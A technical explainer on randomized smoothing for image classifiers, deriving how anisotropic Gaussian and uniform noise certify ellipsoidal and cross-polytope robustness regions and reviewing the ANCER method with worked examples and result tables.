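# Anisotropic noise and ellipsoidal certified regions in randomized smoothing

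## How randomized smoothing certifies a ball

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter it. The usual version uses isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, so the protected region is a ball centred on the input. Later work uses anisotropic noise, whose strength differs between directions, and the protected region becomes an ellipsoid.

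An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker picks so that the classifier gives a wrong answer on x + δ, even though it looks like the original input x to a person. For an image, x is a list of pixel values and δ lists the change to each one. Researchers usually measure δ by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

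Many defences withstand the attacks their inventors tried but fail against stronger ones. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction for a particular input stays the same under every perturbation δ in a stated set, called the certified region, so no attack within that region can change it. Proof methods that analyse a neural network's internals had trouble with large networks; in 2019, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works with networks of any size.

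### The guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses two classifiers. The base classifier f is the network itself, which receives noisy copies of the input x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x. The certificate covers only g, so anyone who wants the protection has to answer queries with g rather than f.

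Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, and Bai Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top class under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer of g is the same for every δ with L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

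Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. The gap r is half the difference between the two terms, so the radius is σr. Most implementations treat all the other classes as one class with probability 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

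The proof asks how much damage a shift can do. When an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All that anyone knows about f is that it gives class A on 90% of the original cloud. The most harmful arrangement of the other 10% puts it where the shifted cloud gains weight fastest, which is on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement is worse.) That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x, and the shift uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them. The probability of class A at the new point is therefore at least

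Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the worked example, class A keeps at least 61% of the vote after a shift of 0.5. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a shift of 0.64, so that is the certified radius.

Only the length of δ enters that expression, because the noise has the same distribution in every direction. The certified region is therefore a ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same class probabilities at x, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at x + δ. This worst case occurs for a linear classifier. Because a neural network generally does not attain it, the true safe region can be larger than the ball, but the vote counts alone are not enough to prove it.

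The argument also assumes that the noise has the same σ at x and at x + δ. This is automatic when σ is a fixed number, but may not hold when σ depends on the input.

Soon afterwards, Alexander Levine, Hadi Salman and their respective colleagues published a different proof of the same radius, based on smoothness. If any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise and then passed through Φ⁻¹, the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The top class therefore keeps its lead within a certain distance of the input. This proof works for averaged confidence scores as well as for votes, and much of the work on ellipsoids builds on it.

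### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from random draws. The standard procedure, which Cohen and colleagues named CERTIFY, runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often f gives that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a figure that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most 0.001.
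4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh draws because reusing the sample that picked the candidate would bias the estimate of its probability upward. Abstention means only that the count was too close to an even split. With 100,000 draws, the candidate needs roughly 50,500 votes to avoid abstention.

Sampling reduces the radius only slightly for an ordinary input. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the bound is about 0.897 instead of 0.9, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The reduction is much larger when nearly all the copies get the same class. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound is only 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Raising this limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

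The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. For each input, there is at most a 0.1% chance, over the random draws, that the reported radius is too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, considers this disqualifying for security-critical uses and says that lowering the error rate takes many more noisy copies. The second claim is too strong. With the same 100,000 draws, reducing the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that their ImageNet results barely depended on this setting. The error rate can be made very small this way, but not zero.

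Computing time is the bigger problem. On a 2019 graphics card, one certificate took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 draws, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet but abstained on 12% of inputs, compared with 1% for 10,000 draws. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

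### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. Abstentions count as failures, as do correct predictions with a smaller radius. The average certified radius is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MACER* that this average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method show how both measures change with σ.

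| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.416 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% | 0.491 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.458 |

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but lowers accuracy, because it also obscures the details that distinguish one class from another. The zeros in the top row appear because sampling limits the certified radius to about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) still describe this trade-off as the basic limit of the method, because no single σ does well at both small and large radii. They also found that the σ giving the largest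 certified radius varied widely across CIFAR-10 test images.

Training matters at least as much as σ. A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify noisy ones correctly, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. Zhai and colleagues trained the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. At σ = 0.5, their average certified radius was 0.726, compared with 0.491 in the table, with almost the same accuracy at radius 0. A gain that large from training alone could easily be mistaken for the benefit of a better noise shape, so a fair comparison of shapes has to hold the training fixed.

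The average certified radius is biased toward easy inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set with two equally common classes and a classifier that always predicts the same one. The classifier is wrong on half the inputs, but because its vote is always unanimous, every correct answer gets the maximum radius. At σ = 1 and 100,000 draws, its average is about 1.9, while a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9 gets about 1.3. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Certified accuracy at several radii is harder to inflate this way, because each input counts at most once at each radius.

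### Covariance matrices and ellipsoids

Describing noise that is not the same in every direction takes more than one number. The covariance matrix Σ has one row and one column for each coordinate of the input. Its diagonal holds the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the noise in each coordinate. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j measures how the noise in coordinates i and j varies together. It is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together, and zero if they are independent. Isotropic noise has σ² all along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

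The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions that the matrix scales without turning. For a covariance matrix they are perpendicular, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the noise along it. Suppose the noise in two pixels has variance 1 each and covariance 0.6. One eigenvector is the direction in which both pixels brighten together, with variance 1.6. The other is the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens, with variance 0.4. The standard deviations are the square roots, 1.26 and 0.63, so the cloud of noise is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

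An ellipsoid is the same figure in any number of dimensions. The set of all δ with

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ r²

is an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ. Its semi-axes, the distances from the centre to the surface along those directions, are r times the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the two pixels and r = 1.28 they are 1.62 and 0.81. If Σ is diagonal, the axes line up with the pixels and the semi-axes are r·σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation in coordinate i; if all the σ_i are equal, the ellipsoid is the familiar ball of radius rσ.

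Most methods keep Σ diagonal because a full matrix would be too large. For an ImageNet input, which has 150,528 coordinates, it would hold more than 22 billion entries. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, call optimizing such a matrix impractical and give each coordinate its own independent noise instead.

### Why a ball can be too small

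A certified ball cannot extend past the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier's answer changes. If that boundary is 0.64 away in one direction and 10 away in all the others, the ball's radius cannot exceed 0.64. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) use this limit to argue for ellipsoids in *ANCER*, citing earlier findings that only a few directions within a reasonably small ball around an input tend to lead to a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues add that some pixels matter more to the decision than others, so equal noise on all of them may blur the important ones more than the classifier can tolerate.

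If the noise is isotropic and only the class probabilities are known, the ball is exactly the set that can be certified. Certifying a region of another shape requires either more information about the base classifier or different noise. Smoothing with Gaussian noise of covariance Σ certifies an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to the standard deviations of the noise along them. How much larger this ellipsoid can be than the ball depends on the shape of the decision boundary near the input. Eiras and colleagues drew the best circle and the best ellipse around each of two inputs in a two-dimensional toy problem. Near one input, the boundary curved so that the two regions nearly coincided, while around the other the ellipse was considerably larger.

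## Why noise with covariance Σ certifies an ellipsoid

Suppose f receives copies of x with Gaussian noise of covariance Σ. The smoothed classifier g then gives the same answer at x + δ as at x whenever

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r,

where r is the gap, computed from p_A and p_B exactly as for isotropic noise.

The left-hand side, called the Mahalanobis length of δ, measures δ in standard deviations of the noise, with a separate unit for each principal axis of the noise. For isotropic noise it is ‖δ‖/σ, and the condition becomes the usual ‖δ‖ < σr. Some papers write ≤ instead of <, which affects only the surface of the ellipsoid, where two classes can tie.

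The noise on the two pixels from before has variance 1 each and covariance 0.6. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then r = 1.28. Brightening both pixels by 1 gives a Mahalanobis length of 1.12, which is inside the certified region. Brightening one by 1 and darkening the other by 1 gives 2.24, which is outside, although both perturbations have the same L2 norm of 1.41.

The sampling procedure hardly changes. A program multiplies each draw of standard normal noise by a matrix before adding it to the input, then counts votes and computes the confidence bound as usual.

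### Proof by rescaling the input

The shortest proof turns the problem back into the isotropic one. Let z be isotropic noise with standard deviation 1, and let Σ^(1/2) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ and the square roots of its eigenvalues. The product Σ^(1/2)z then has covariance Σ. Define a new base classifier h that multiplies its input by Σ^(1/2) and passes the result to the network, so that h(u) = f(Σ^(1/2)u). For every draw of z,

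f(x + δ + Σ^(1/2)z) = h(Σ^(−1/2)x + Σ^(−1/2)δ + z).

The left side is one query to f under noise of covariance Σ. The right side is one query to h under isotropic noise, at an input shifted by Σ^(−1/2)δ. The two sides are equal for every noise draw, so the class probabilities and r are the same for both. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including h. The smoothed prediction therefore stays the same as long as the L2 norm of Σ^(−1/2)δ is below r, or equivalently δᵀΣ⁻¹δ < r².

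In the rescaled coordinates of the two-pixel example, the certified region is a circle of radius 1.28. Undoing the rescaling stretches the circle along one diagonal and shrinks it along the other, which gives back the ellipse.

Hong and colleagues prove their general theorem this way, and they also allow the noise to have a nonzero mean μ. Adding μ to every noisy copy is equivalent to replacing f(z) with f(z + μ), which is another base classifier. The mean therefore does not appear in the formula for the region, although it can still change p_A and p_B.

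### Proof from the slope of the smoothed score

Eiras and colleagues instead extend the smoothness proof for isotropic noise. Suppose the score of each class is L-Lipschitz in some norm, meaning that a perturbation δ changes it by at most L‖δ‖. The top class's score then falls by at most L‖δ‖ and the runner-up's rises by at most L‖δ‖, so if the top class leads by D, it stays on top under every perturbation smaller than D/(2L). If the score of a class is Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise, the lead is 2r. It remains to show that L = 1 when the norm is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

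Let g(x) now be the probability of one class under noise v, and let p = g(x).

1. A step of Mahalanobis length 1 has the form Σ^(1/2)u, where u is a vector of length 1. Differentiating the Gaussian average shows that g changes along this step at the rate E[f(x + v) · t], where t = uᵀΣ^(−1/2)v and f(x + v) is the base classifier's score for the class, between 0 and 1.
2. The variable t has a standard normal distribution for every Σ and every u. The covariance matrix has disappeared from the problem.
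3. Among all functions f with average p, the one that makes E[f · t] largest equals 1 where t ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere. That set is a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary. The resulting rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.
4. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(g) changes at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) · 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = 1.

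At p = 0.9, for example, g can change by at most 0.176 per standard deviation, and Φ⁻¹ multiplies small changes by 5.70, so Φ⁻¹(g) can change by at most 0.176 × 5.70 ≈ 1 per standard deviation.

Step 3 relies on the half-space being the worst case. Eiras and colleagues check that it has the right average and compute its rate, but they do not explain why no other function has a higher rate. Any other function with average p has less weight at large values of t and more at smaller ones, which can only lower the average of f · t. The half-space's boundary is perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ, rather than to δ as in the isotropic proof, so it is usually tilted in the original coordinates.

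Like the isotropic proof, both of these proofs need the same noise at x and at x + δ, because the rescaling proof uses a single function h for both points and the slope proof follows a single function g along the line between them.

### Neither proof gives a larger region

For Gaussian noise, the rescaling and slope proofs give exactly the same ellipsoid from the same noise and the same votes, so any difference between the two methods in measured certified accuracy must come from the training or the choice of noise. Hong and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue, for Gaussian noise, that rescaling yields tighter certificates because it avoids an upper bound on a gradient. Two of the same researchers, Hong and Hong (2022), had already written in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* that their theoretical results match those of Eiras and colleagues and that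 only the derivation differs.

The upper bound on the gradient is tight because the half-space attains it. No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a larger region. If δ lies outside the ellipsoid, then in the rescaled coordinates it lies outside the ball of radius r. Cohen and colleagues showed that some base classifier with the same probabilities then has a smoothed prediction that changes under the rescaled perturbation. Undoing the rescaling gives a base classifier whose smoothed prediction changes at δ under noise of covariance Σ.

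Eiras and colleagues do have one bound with a lot of slack, for noise drawn from a mixture of several Gaussians. There they bound the slope of the raw probability instead of Φ⁻¹ of it, and their certificate is

√(δᵀB⁻¹δ) ≤ (p_A − p_B)/√(2π),

where B⁻¹ is the weighted average of the inverse covariance matrices. A mixture with one component is ordinary Gaussian noise, so the two results ought to agree in that case. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, however, the mixture formula allows a Mahalanobis length of only 0.32, compared with 1.28 from the ellipsoid theorem. Part of the loss comes from a slip, since the formula uses √(π/2) where their own slope bound is √(2/π). The correct constant would give 0.50, which is still less than half of what the ellipsoid theorem allows.

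### Earlier versions of the theorem

The ellipsoid theorem predates all of these papers. Two groups working on image transformations proved versions of it in their appendices in 2020. Eiras and colleagues credit both groups in a footnote.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to certify a classifier against rotations and translations. They added noise to the parameters of the transformation, such as the angle, instead of to the pixels. Their theorem allows any positive-definite covariance matrix and any transformation that composes, meaning that applying it with parameter γ and then with β is the same as applying it once with β + γ. Adding noise to pixels composes exactly, so the ellipsoid for pixel noise is a special case. (Rotating a digital image does not compose, because interpolation between pixels leaves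 a small error each time, and most of their paper deals with that error.)

Their proof follows the Neyman–Pearson argument of Cohen and colleagues, with tilted half-spaces. It also gives a lower bound on the vote after the shift:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

When both pixels in the example brighten by 1, the top class keeps at least 56% of the vote. Fischer and colleagues needed only the isotropic case of the theorem, so they immediately set Σ = σ²I.

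Linyi Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) proved the version for a diagonal covariance matrix in *TSS*. They worked out the sets of points where the ratio between the probability densities of the shifted and original noise is below a given threshold. For Gaussian noise these sets are again half-spaces, so the same inequality follows.

They also use unequal noise to certify rotation or scaling combined with a change of brightness. They add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, plus one random brightness shift of standard deviation σ_b that all pixels share. A pixel change of L2 norm M together with a brightness change of b is then safe if √(M²/σ² + b²/σ_b²) < r. The shared shift makes the total noise correlated across pixels. With σ² = 0.4 and σ_b² = 0.6, two pixels have variance 1 each and covariance 0.6, as in the running example.

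### Uniform noise and other families

Gaussian noise is not essential to either proof. Eiras and colleagues also work out the case of uniform noise, in which coordinate i receives a random amount between −λ_i and λ_i. The noisy copies then fill a box around x. The answer stays the same for every δ with

|δ_1|/λ_1 + … + |δ_n|/λ_n < p_A − p_B.

In two dimensions this region is a diamond with its corners on the axes. In general it is a generalized cross-polytope, which is to the L1 ball what the ellipsoid is to the L2 ball. (The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes.)

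Moving the box by δ_i along axis i puts a fraction |δ_i|/(2λ_i) of it outside its original position. The probability of any class can change by at most that fraction, so the lead of the top class shrinks by at most |δ_i|/λ_i. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1, λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 2, the corners of the diamond are 0.8 from the centre along the first axis and 1.6 along the second. The corners on axis i are never more than λ_i from the centre, because p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1.

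All such results follow from rescaling. If isotropic noise z certifies every δ with ‖δ‖ < R in some norm, then noise Bz + μ certifies every δ with ‖B⁻¹δ‖ < R, for any invertible matrix B. Hong and colleagues apply this rule to five families of noise and the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. (The L∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate.) They point out that the rule also works for methods that find R numerically rather than from a formula. The table gives four of their cases, with a separate scale factor σ_i for each coordinate and all classes but the top one treated as one class. In the table, δ/σ is the vector of ratios δ_i/σ_i.

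| Noise before scaling | Certified region | Shape in two dimensions | Bound at p_A = 0.9, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation λ | ‖δ/σ‖₂ ≤ λΦ⁻¹(p_A) | Ellipse | 1.28 |
| Laplace, scale λ | ‖δ/σ‖₁ ≤ −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)) | Diamond | 1.61 |
| Uniform between −λ and λ | ‖δ/σ‖₁ ≤ 2λ(p_A − ½) | Diamond | 0.80 |
| Density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | ‖δ/σ‖∞ ≤ −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)) | Rectangle | 1.61 |

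The bounds in the last column do not rank the families, because λ = 1 means a different amount of noise in each row.

Hong and colleagues also list L1 and L∞ certificates for Gaussian noise, but both regions lie inside the ellipsoid, so they certify no additional perturbations. The L1 region is a cross-polytope with its corners on the ellipsoid's surface, and the L∞ region is a box, which is very small in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, isotropic noise with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9 certifies changes of up to 1.28/√3072, or about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, to every coordinate at once.

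Correlated noise is simpler in the Gaussian case than in the others because rotating isotropic Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. Every B that produces the same covariance BBᵀ therefore gives the same ellipsoid. This isn't true of uniform noise in a box, where rotating the box before stretching it can change the certified region without changing the covariance.

### The largest ball inside the ellipsoid

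Most published results are L2 radii, so comparing an ellipsoid with them requires the largest ball that fits inside it. If σ_min is the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction, then

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ‖δ‖/σ_min,

with equality when δ points along the narrowest axis. Every δ with L2 norm below r·σ_min is therefore inside the ellipsoid. A larger ball would stick out along the narrowest axis, so the inscribed ball has radius exactly r·σ_min. The theorem that Hong and Hong state for Gaussian noise gives only this ball, although their noise certifies the whole ellipsoid. The same argument works for uniform noise, where the largest L1 ball inside the cross-polytope has radius (p_A − p_B) times the smallest λ_i.

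For independent noise, σ_min is the smallest σ_i. For correlated noise, it is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which can be much smaller than the standard deviation of any single coordinate. In the running example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.4, so the radius is 1.28 × 0.63 = 0.81. Using each pixel's standard deviation of 1 instead would give 1.28, which is too large.

Increasing any σ_i can shrink the ball, even though only the smallest appears explicitly in the formula, because r depends on all of them through p_A. More noise on any coordinate that matters to the classifier usually lowers p_A.

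### Differences in notation

The meaning of Σ varies between papers. Eiras and colleagues use it for the covariance matrix, as we do here. Hong and colleagues also call it a covariance matrix, but in their theorem it is the matrix that multiplies the isotropic noise, which is B in the rule above. Its diagonal entries are therefore standard deviations, and their condition ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖₂ ≤ R is correct without a square root. A reader who takes an entry of 4 for a variance will calculate a semi-axis of 2r instead of 4r. A figure caption in the same paper, however, uses Σ for the true covariance matrix. The paper's list of noise families also gives the Gaussian density as exp(−‖z/λ‖²), without the usual factor of ½. As written, that noise has standard deviation λ/√2, but the radius listed next to it is correct for standard deviation λ.

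A more serious slip occurs in work on ellipsoids whose axes do not line up with the pixels. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, in *RANCER*, write the covariance matrix as UΣ̂Uᵀ, where the columns of U are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Σ̂ holds its eigenvalues. They generate the noise by drawing from N(0, Σ̂) and multiplying by U. Their certificate, however, is √(δᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ) ≤ r, which describes an ellipsoid lined up with the pixels. The correct condition is

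√(δᵀUΣ̂⁻¹Uᵀδ) ≤ r.

The error matters if anyone uses the formula to check a particular perturbation. In the two-pixel example, Σ̂ has diagonal entries 1.6 and 0.4. For a perturbation that brightens only the first pixel, by 1.5, the formula as Rumezhak and colleagues wrote it gives 1.19. This is below 1.28, so the perturbation would count as certified. The correct value is 1.88, which puts the perturbation well outside the ellipse. The error does not affect volumes or inscribed balls, because a rotation leaves the axis lengths unchanged.

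### A classifier with a flat boundary

The theorem's bound is tightest for a linear classifier. Suppose x is at the origin and f gives class A when the first coordinate is below 1 and class B otherwise, so the decision boundary is a straight line at distance 1 from x. The noise has standard deviation 1 along the first axis and s along the second, so Σ has diagonal entries 1 and s².

The second coordinate has no influence on the vote. Class A wins whenever the noise in the first coordinate is below 1, so p_A = Φ(1) = 0.84 and r = Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 1 for every s. The certified region is

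δ_1² + δ_2²/s² < 1,

an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and s. It touches the boundary at the point (1, 0) for every value of s. When s = 10, the ellipse is ten times as long as the circle for s = 1 and has ten times the area, even though the classifier and its boundary are exactly the same. The inscribed ball has radius 1 in both cases. If s falls to 0.5, its radius falls to 0.5 as well, while the true distance to the boundary is still 1.

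Changing the noise along the first axis doesn't change how far the ellipse reaches in that direction. With standard deviation σ_1, the boundary is 1/σ_1 standard deviations away, so r = 1/σ_1 and the semi-axis σ_1·r is still 1.

The same holds for any flat boundary wᵀδ = b, with b > 0, and any covariance matrix Σ. The noise changes wᵀδ by a random amount with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so r = b/√(wᵀΣw). The largest value of wᵀδ on the ellipsoid is r√(wᵀΣw), which equals b, so the ellipsoid always touches the boundary without crossing it.

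The point of contact does depend on Σ. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and covariance 0.6 between them, r is still 1 for the boundary at δ_1 = 1, but the ellipse now touches it at (1, 0.6). The nearest boundary point is at distance 1 along the first axis, and the ellipse reaches only 0.8 in that direction.

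## Choosing the ellipsoid of greatest volume for each input

Eiras and colleagues argue that a certificate should show where the safe region lies and how far it extends in each direction, not just the distance to its nearest edge. A ball's radius reflects only that distance, so they call ball certificates "uninformative in terms of the shape of decision boundaries".

Some of their CIFAR-10 examples are altered images that a person can barely tell from the originals and that lie outside the best certified ball but inside the ellipsoid. For one image they also computed the Hessian of the classifier's score, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvectors include the directions in which the score curves most and least. The ball covered nearly as much as the ellipsoid in the plane of the two most curved directions, but the ellipsoid covered clearly more in the plane of the most and least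 curved directions.

One certified region is superior to another, as the term is used here, if it contains the other. Replacing a ball with an ellipsoid that contains it preserves the original guarantee and extends it to more perturbations, which is the strongest argument for the approach. The superset condition requires the ellipsoid to contain the best ball for the same input.

Containment alone does not measure how much larger the new region is, so Eiras and colleagues also compare volumes. In n dimensions, an ellipsoid with semi-axes r·σ_i has volume

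V = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) · rⁿ · σ_1σ_2⋯σ_n,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first factor depends only on n. The nth root of the rest is the proxy radius,

r · (σ_1σ_2⋯σ_n)^(1/n),

which is the gap times the geometric mean of the standard deviations. A ball with this radius has the same volume as the ellipsoid. For the two-pixel ellipse with semi-axes 1.62 and 0.81, the proxy radius is 1.15. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise calls volume the natural scalar measure of such regions.

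### How ANCER searches for the noise

Safe directions differ between inputs, so a noise shape that suits one image can do worse than isotropic noise on another. ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, therefore chooses the noise separately for each input. When they instead averaged the optimized shapes and used the result for all inputs, the certificates shrank considerably. ANCER extends earlier work on balls by Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020). *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* gave each input its own σ and used gradient ascent to maximize the certified radius σ·r(x, σ). When σ was also adapted during training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet over the strongest baseline.

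Let R_iso be the radius of this best ball. ANCER is meant to solve the problem

maximize r(x, Σ) · (σ_1σ_2⋯σ_n)^(1/n), subject to r(x, Σ) · min σ_i ≥ R_iso.

The first expression is the proxy radius. The constraint is the superset condition, because its left side is the radius of the inscribed ball. Since r changes with every σ_i and the program can only estimate it by sampling, Eiras and colleagues replace the hard constraint with a reward for a large inscribed ball:

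maximize r · (σ_1σ_2⋯σ_n)^(1/n) + κ · r · min σ_i, subject to σ_i ≥ σ̄ for every i.

Here σ̄ is the best isotropic σ for the input, and κ is the weight of the reward, 2 by default. At the start, every σ_i equals σ̄, and the proxy radius and the inscribed ball's radius both equal R_iso, so with the default κ the ball contributes two thirds of the total.

1. Find σ̄ with the method of Alfarra and colleagues and set every σ_i to it.
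2. Draw 100 vectors of standard normal noise, multiply coordinate i by σ_i, add the results to the input and average the network's class scores over the 100 copies.
3. Compute r from the two highest averages. Because each noisy copy is a differentiable function of the σ_i, backpropagation gives the slope of the objective with respect to all of them at once.
4. Change the σ_i by one step of Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter.
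5. Raise any σ_i that has fallen below σ̄ back to σ̄.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a total of 100 rounds, then run CERTIFY with the final noise and fresh draws.

The published code limits the averaged scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before it computes r. While the top class scores above 0.999 and the runner-up below 0.001, r stays constant, so increasing any σ_i raises the objective. The search therefore keeps increasing the noise on an easy input until the network's confidence begins to fall.

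Neither the floor nor the reward guarantees the superset condition. The floor keeps min σ_i at or above σ̄, but the inscribed ball can still shrink if r falls. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not require the floor, but they keep the floor because it improved their results.

The search also optimizes a slightly different quantity from the one CERTIFY later measures, because it averages scores over 100 copies, while CERTIFY counts votes and applies a confidence bound. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) raises this objection to the isotropic methods that ANCER builds on, calling the practice inconsistent but not incorrect. A poor search can make the ellipsoid smaller than necessary, but the certificate for the chosen noise is still valid. Certificates for differently chosen noise could conflict with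 each other, so ANCER stores every certified region in memory and checks later regions against the stored ones.

### What the objective rewards

A flat boundary shows how the objective distributes noise. Suppose one of two pixels has ten times as much influence as the other, and the classifier changes its answer on the line 10δ_1 + δ_2 = √101. The line is at distance 1 from the input, so the best circle has radius 1. If the noise on the two pixels is independent, the gap is

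r = √101 / √(100σ_1² + σ_2²).

Only the ratio of σ_2 to σ_1 affects the ellipse, because doubling σ_1 and σ_2 together halves r and leaves the ellipse unchanged. The table gives the best ellipse for three versions of the problem.

| Version of the problem | σ_2/σ_1 | Semi-axes | Proxy radius | Inscribed circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume with the exact superset condition | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
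| ANCER's relaxed problem, κ = 2 | 6.2 | 0.85 and 5.3 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| Volume alone | 10 | 0.71 and 7.1 | 2.25 | 0.71 |

Maximizing volume alone gives the less influential pixel ten times as much noise. More generally, for any flat boundary wᵀδ = b, volume is greatest when each σ_i is inversely proportional to |w_i|, so that every pixel's noise affects the decision equally.

The exact superset condition rules out any gain in this example. The best circle touches the line at one point, and a larger region that contains the circle must touch the line at the same point. An ellipse with its axes along the two pixels cannot meet both conditions unless it is a circle. The relaxed problem allows a region that more than doubles the proxy radius but reduces the circle's radius by 15%. Real decision boundaries are curved, and on most inputs in the experiments of Eiras and colleagues, the inscribed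 ball did not shrink.

Eiras and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. When they plotted the optimized σ_i for several CIFAR-10 images, the largest values were generally on the pixels that had least to do with the object, often in the background. The plots can therefore also show roughly which parts of an image the classifier can do without.

### Measured gains in volume

The next table gives average proxy radii. Eiras and colleagues trained the networks with the method of Cohen and colleagues, except for the ImageNet networks, which they took from Cohen and colleagues. Misclassified inputs count as zero. For a ball, the proxy radius is the ordinary radius.

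| Dataset | σ in training | Same σ for every input | Best σ for each input | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.263 | 0.299 | 0.676 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.402 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.492 | 0.563 | 0.998 |
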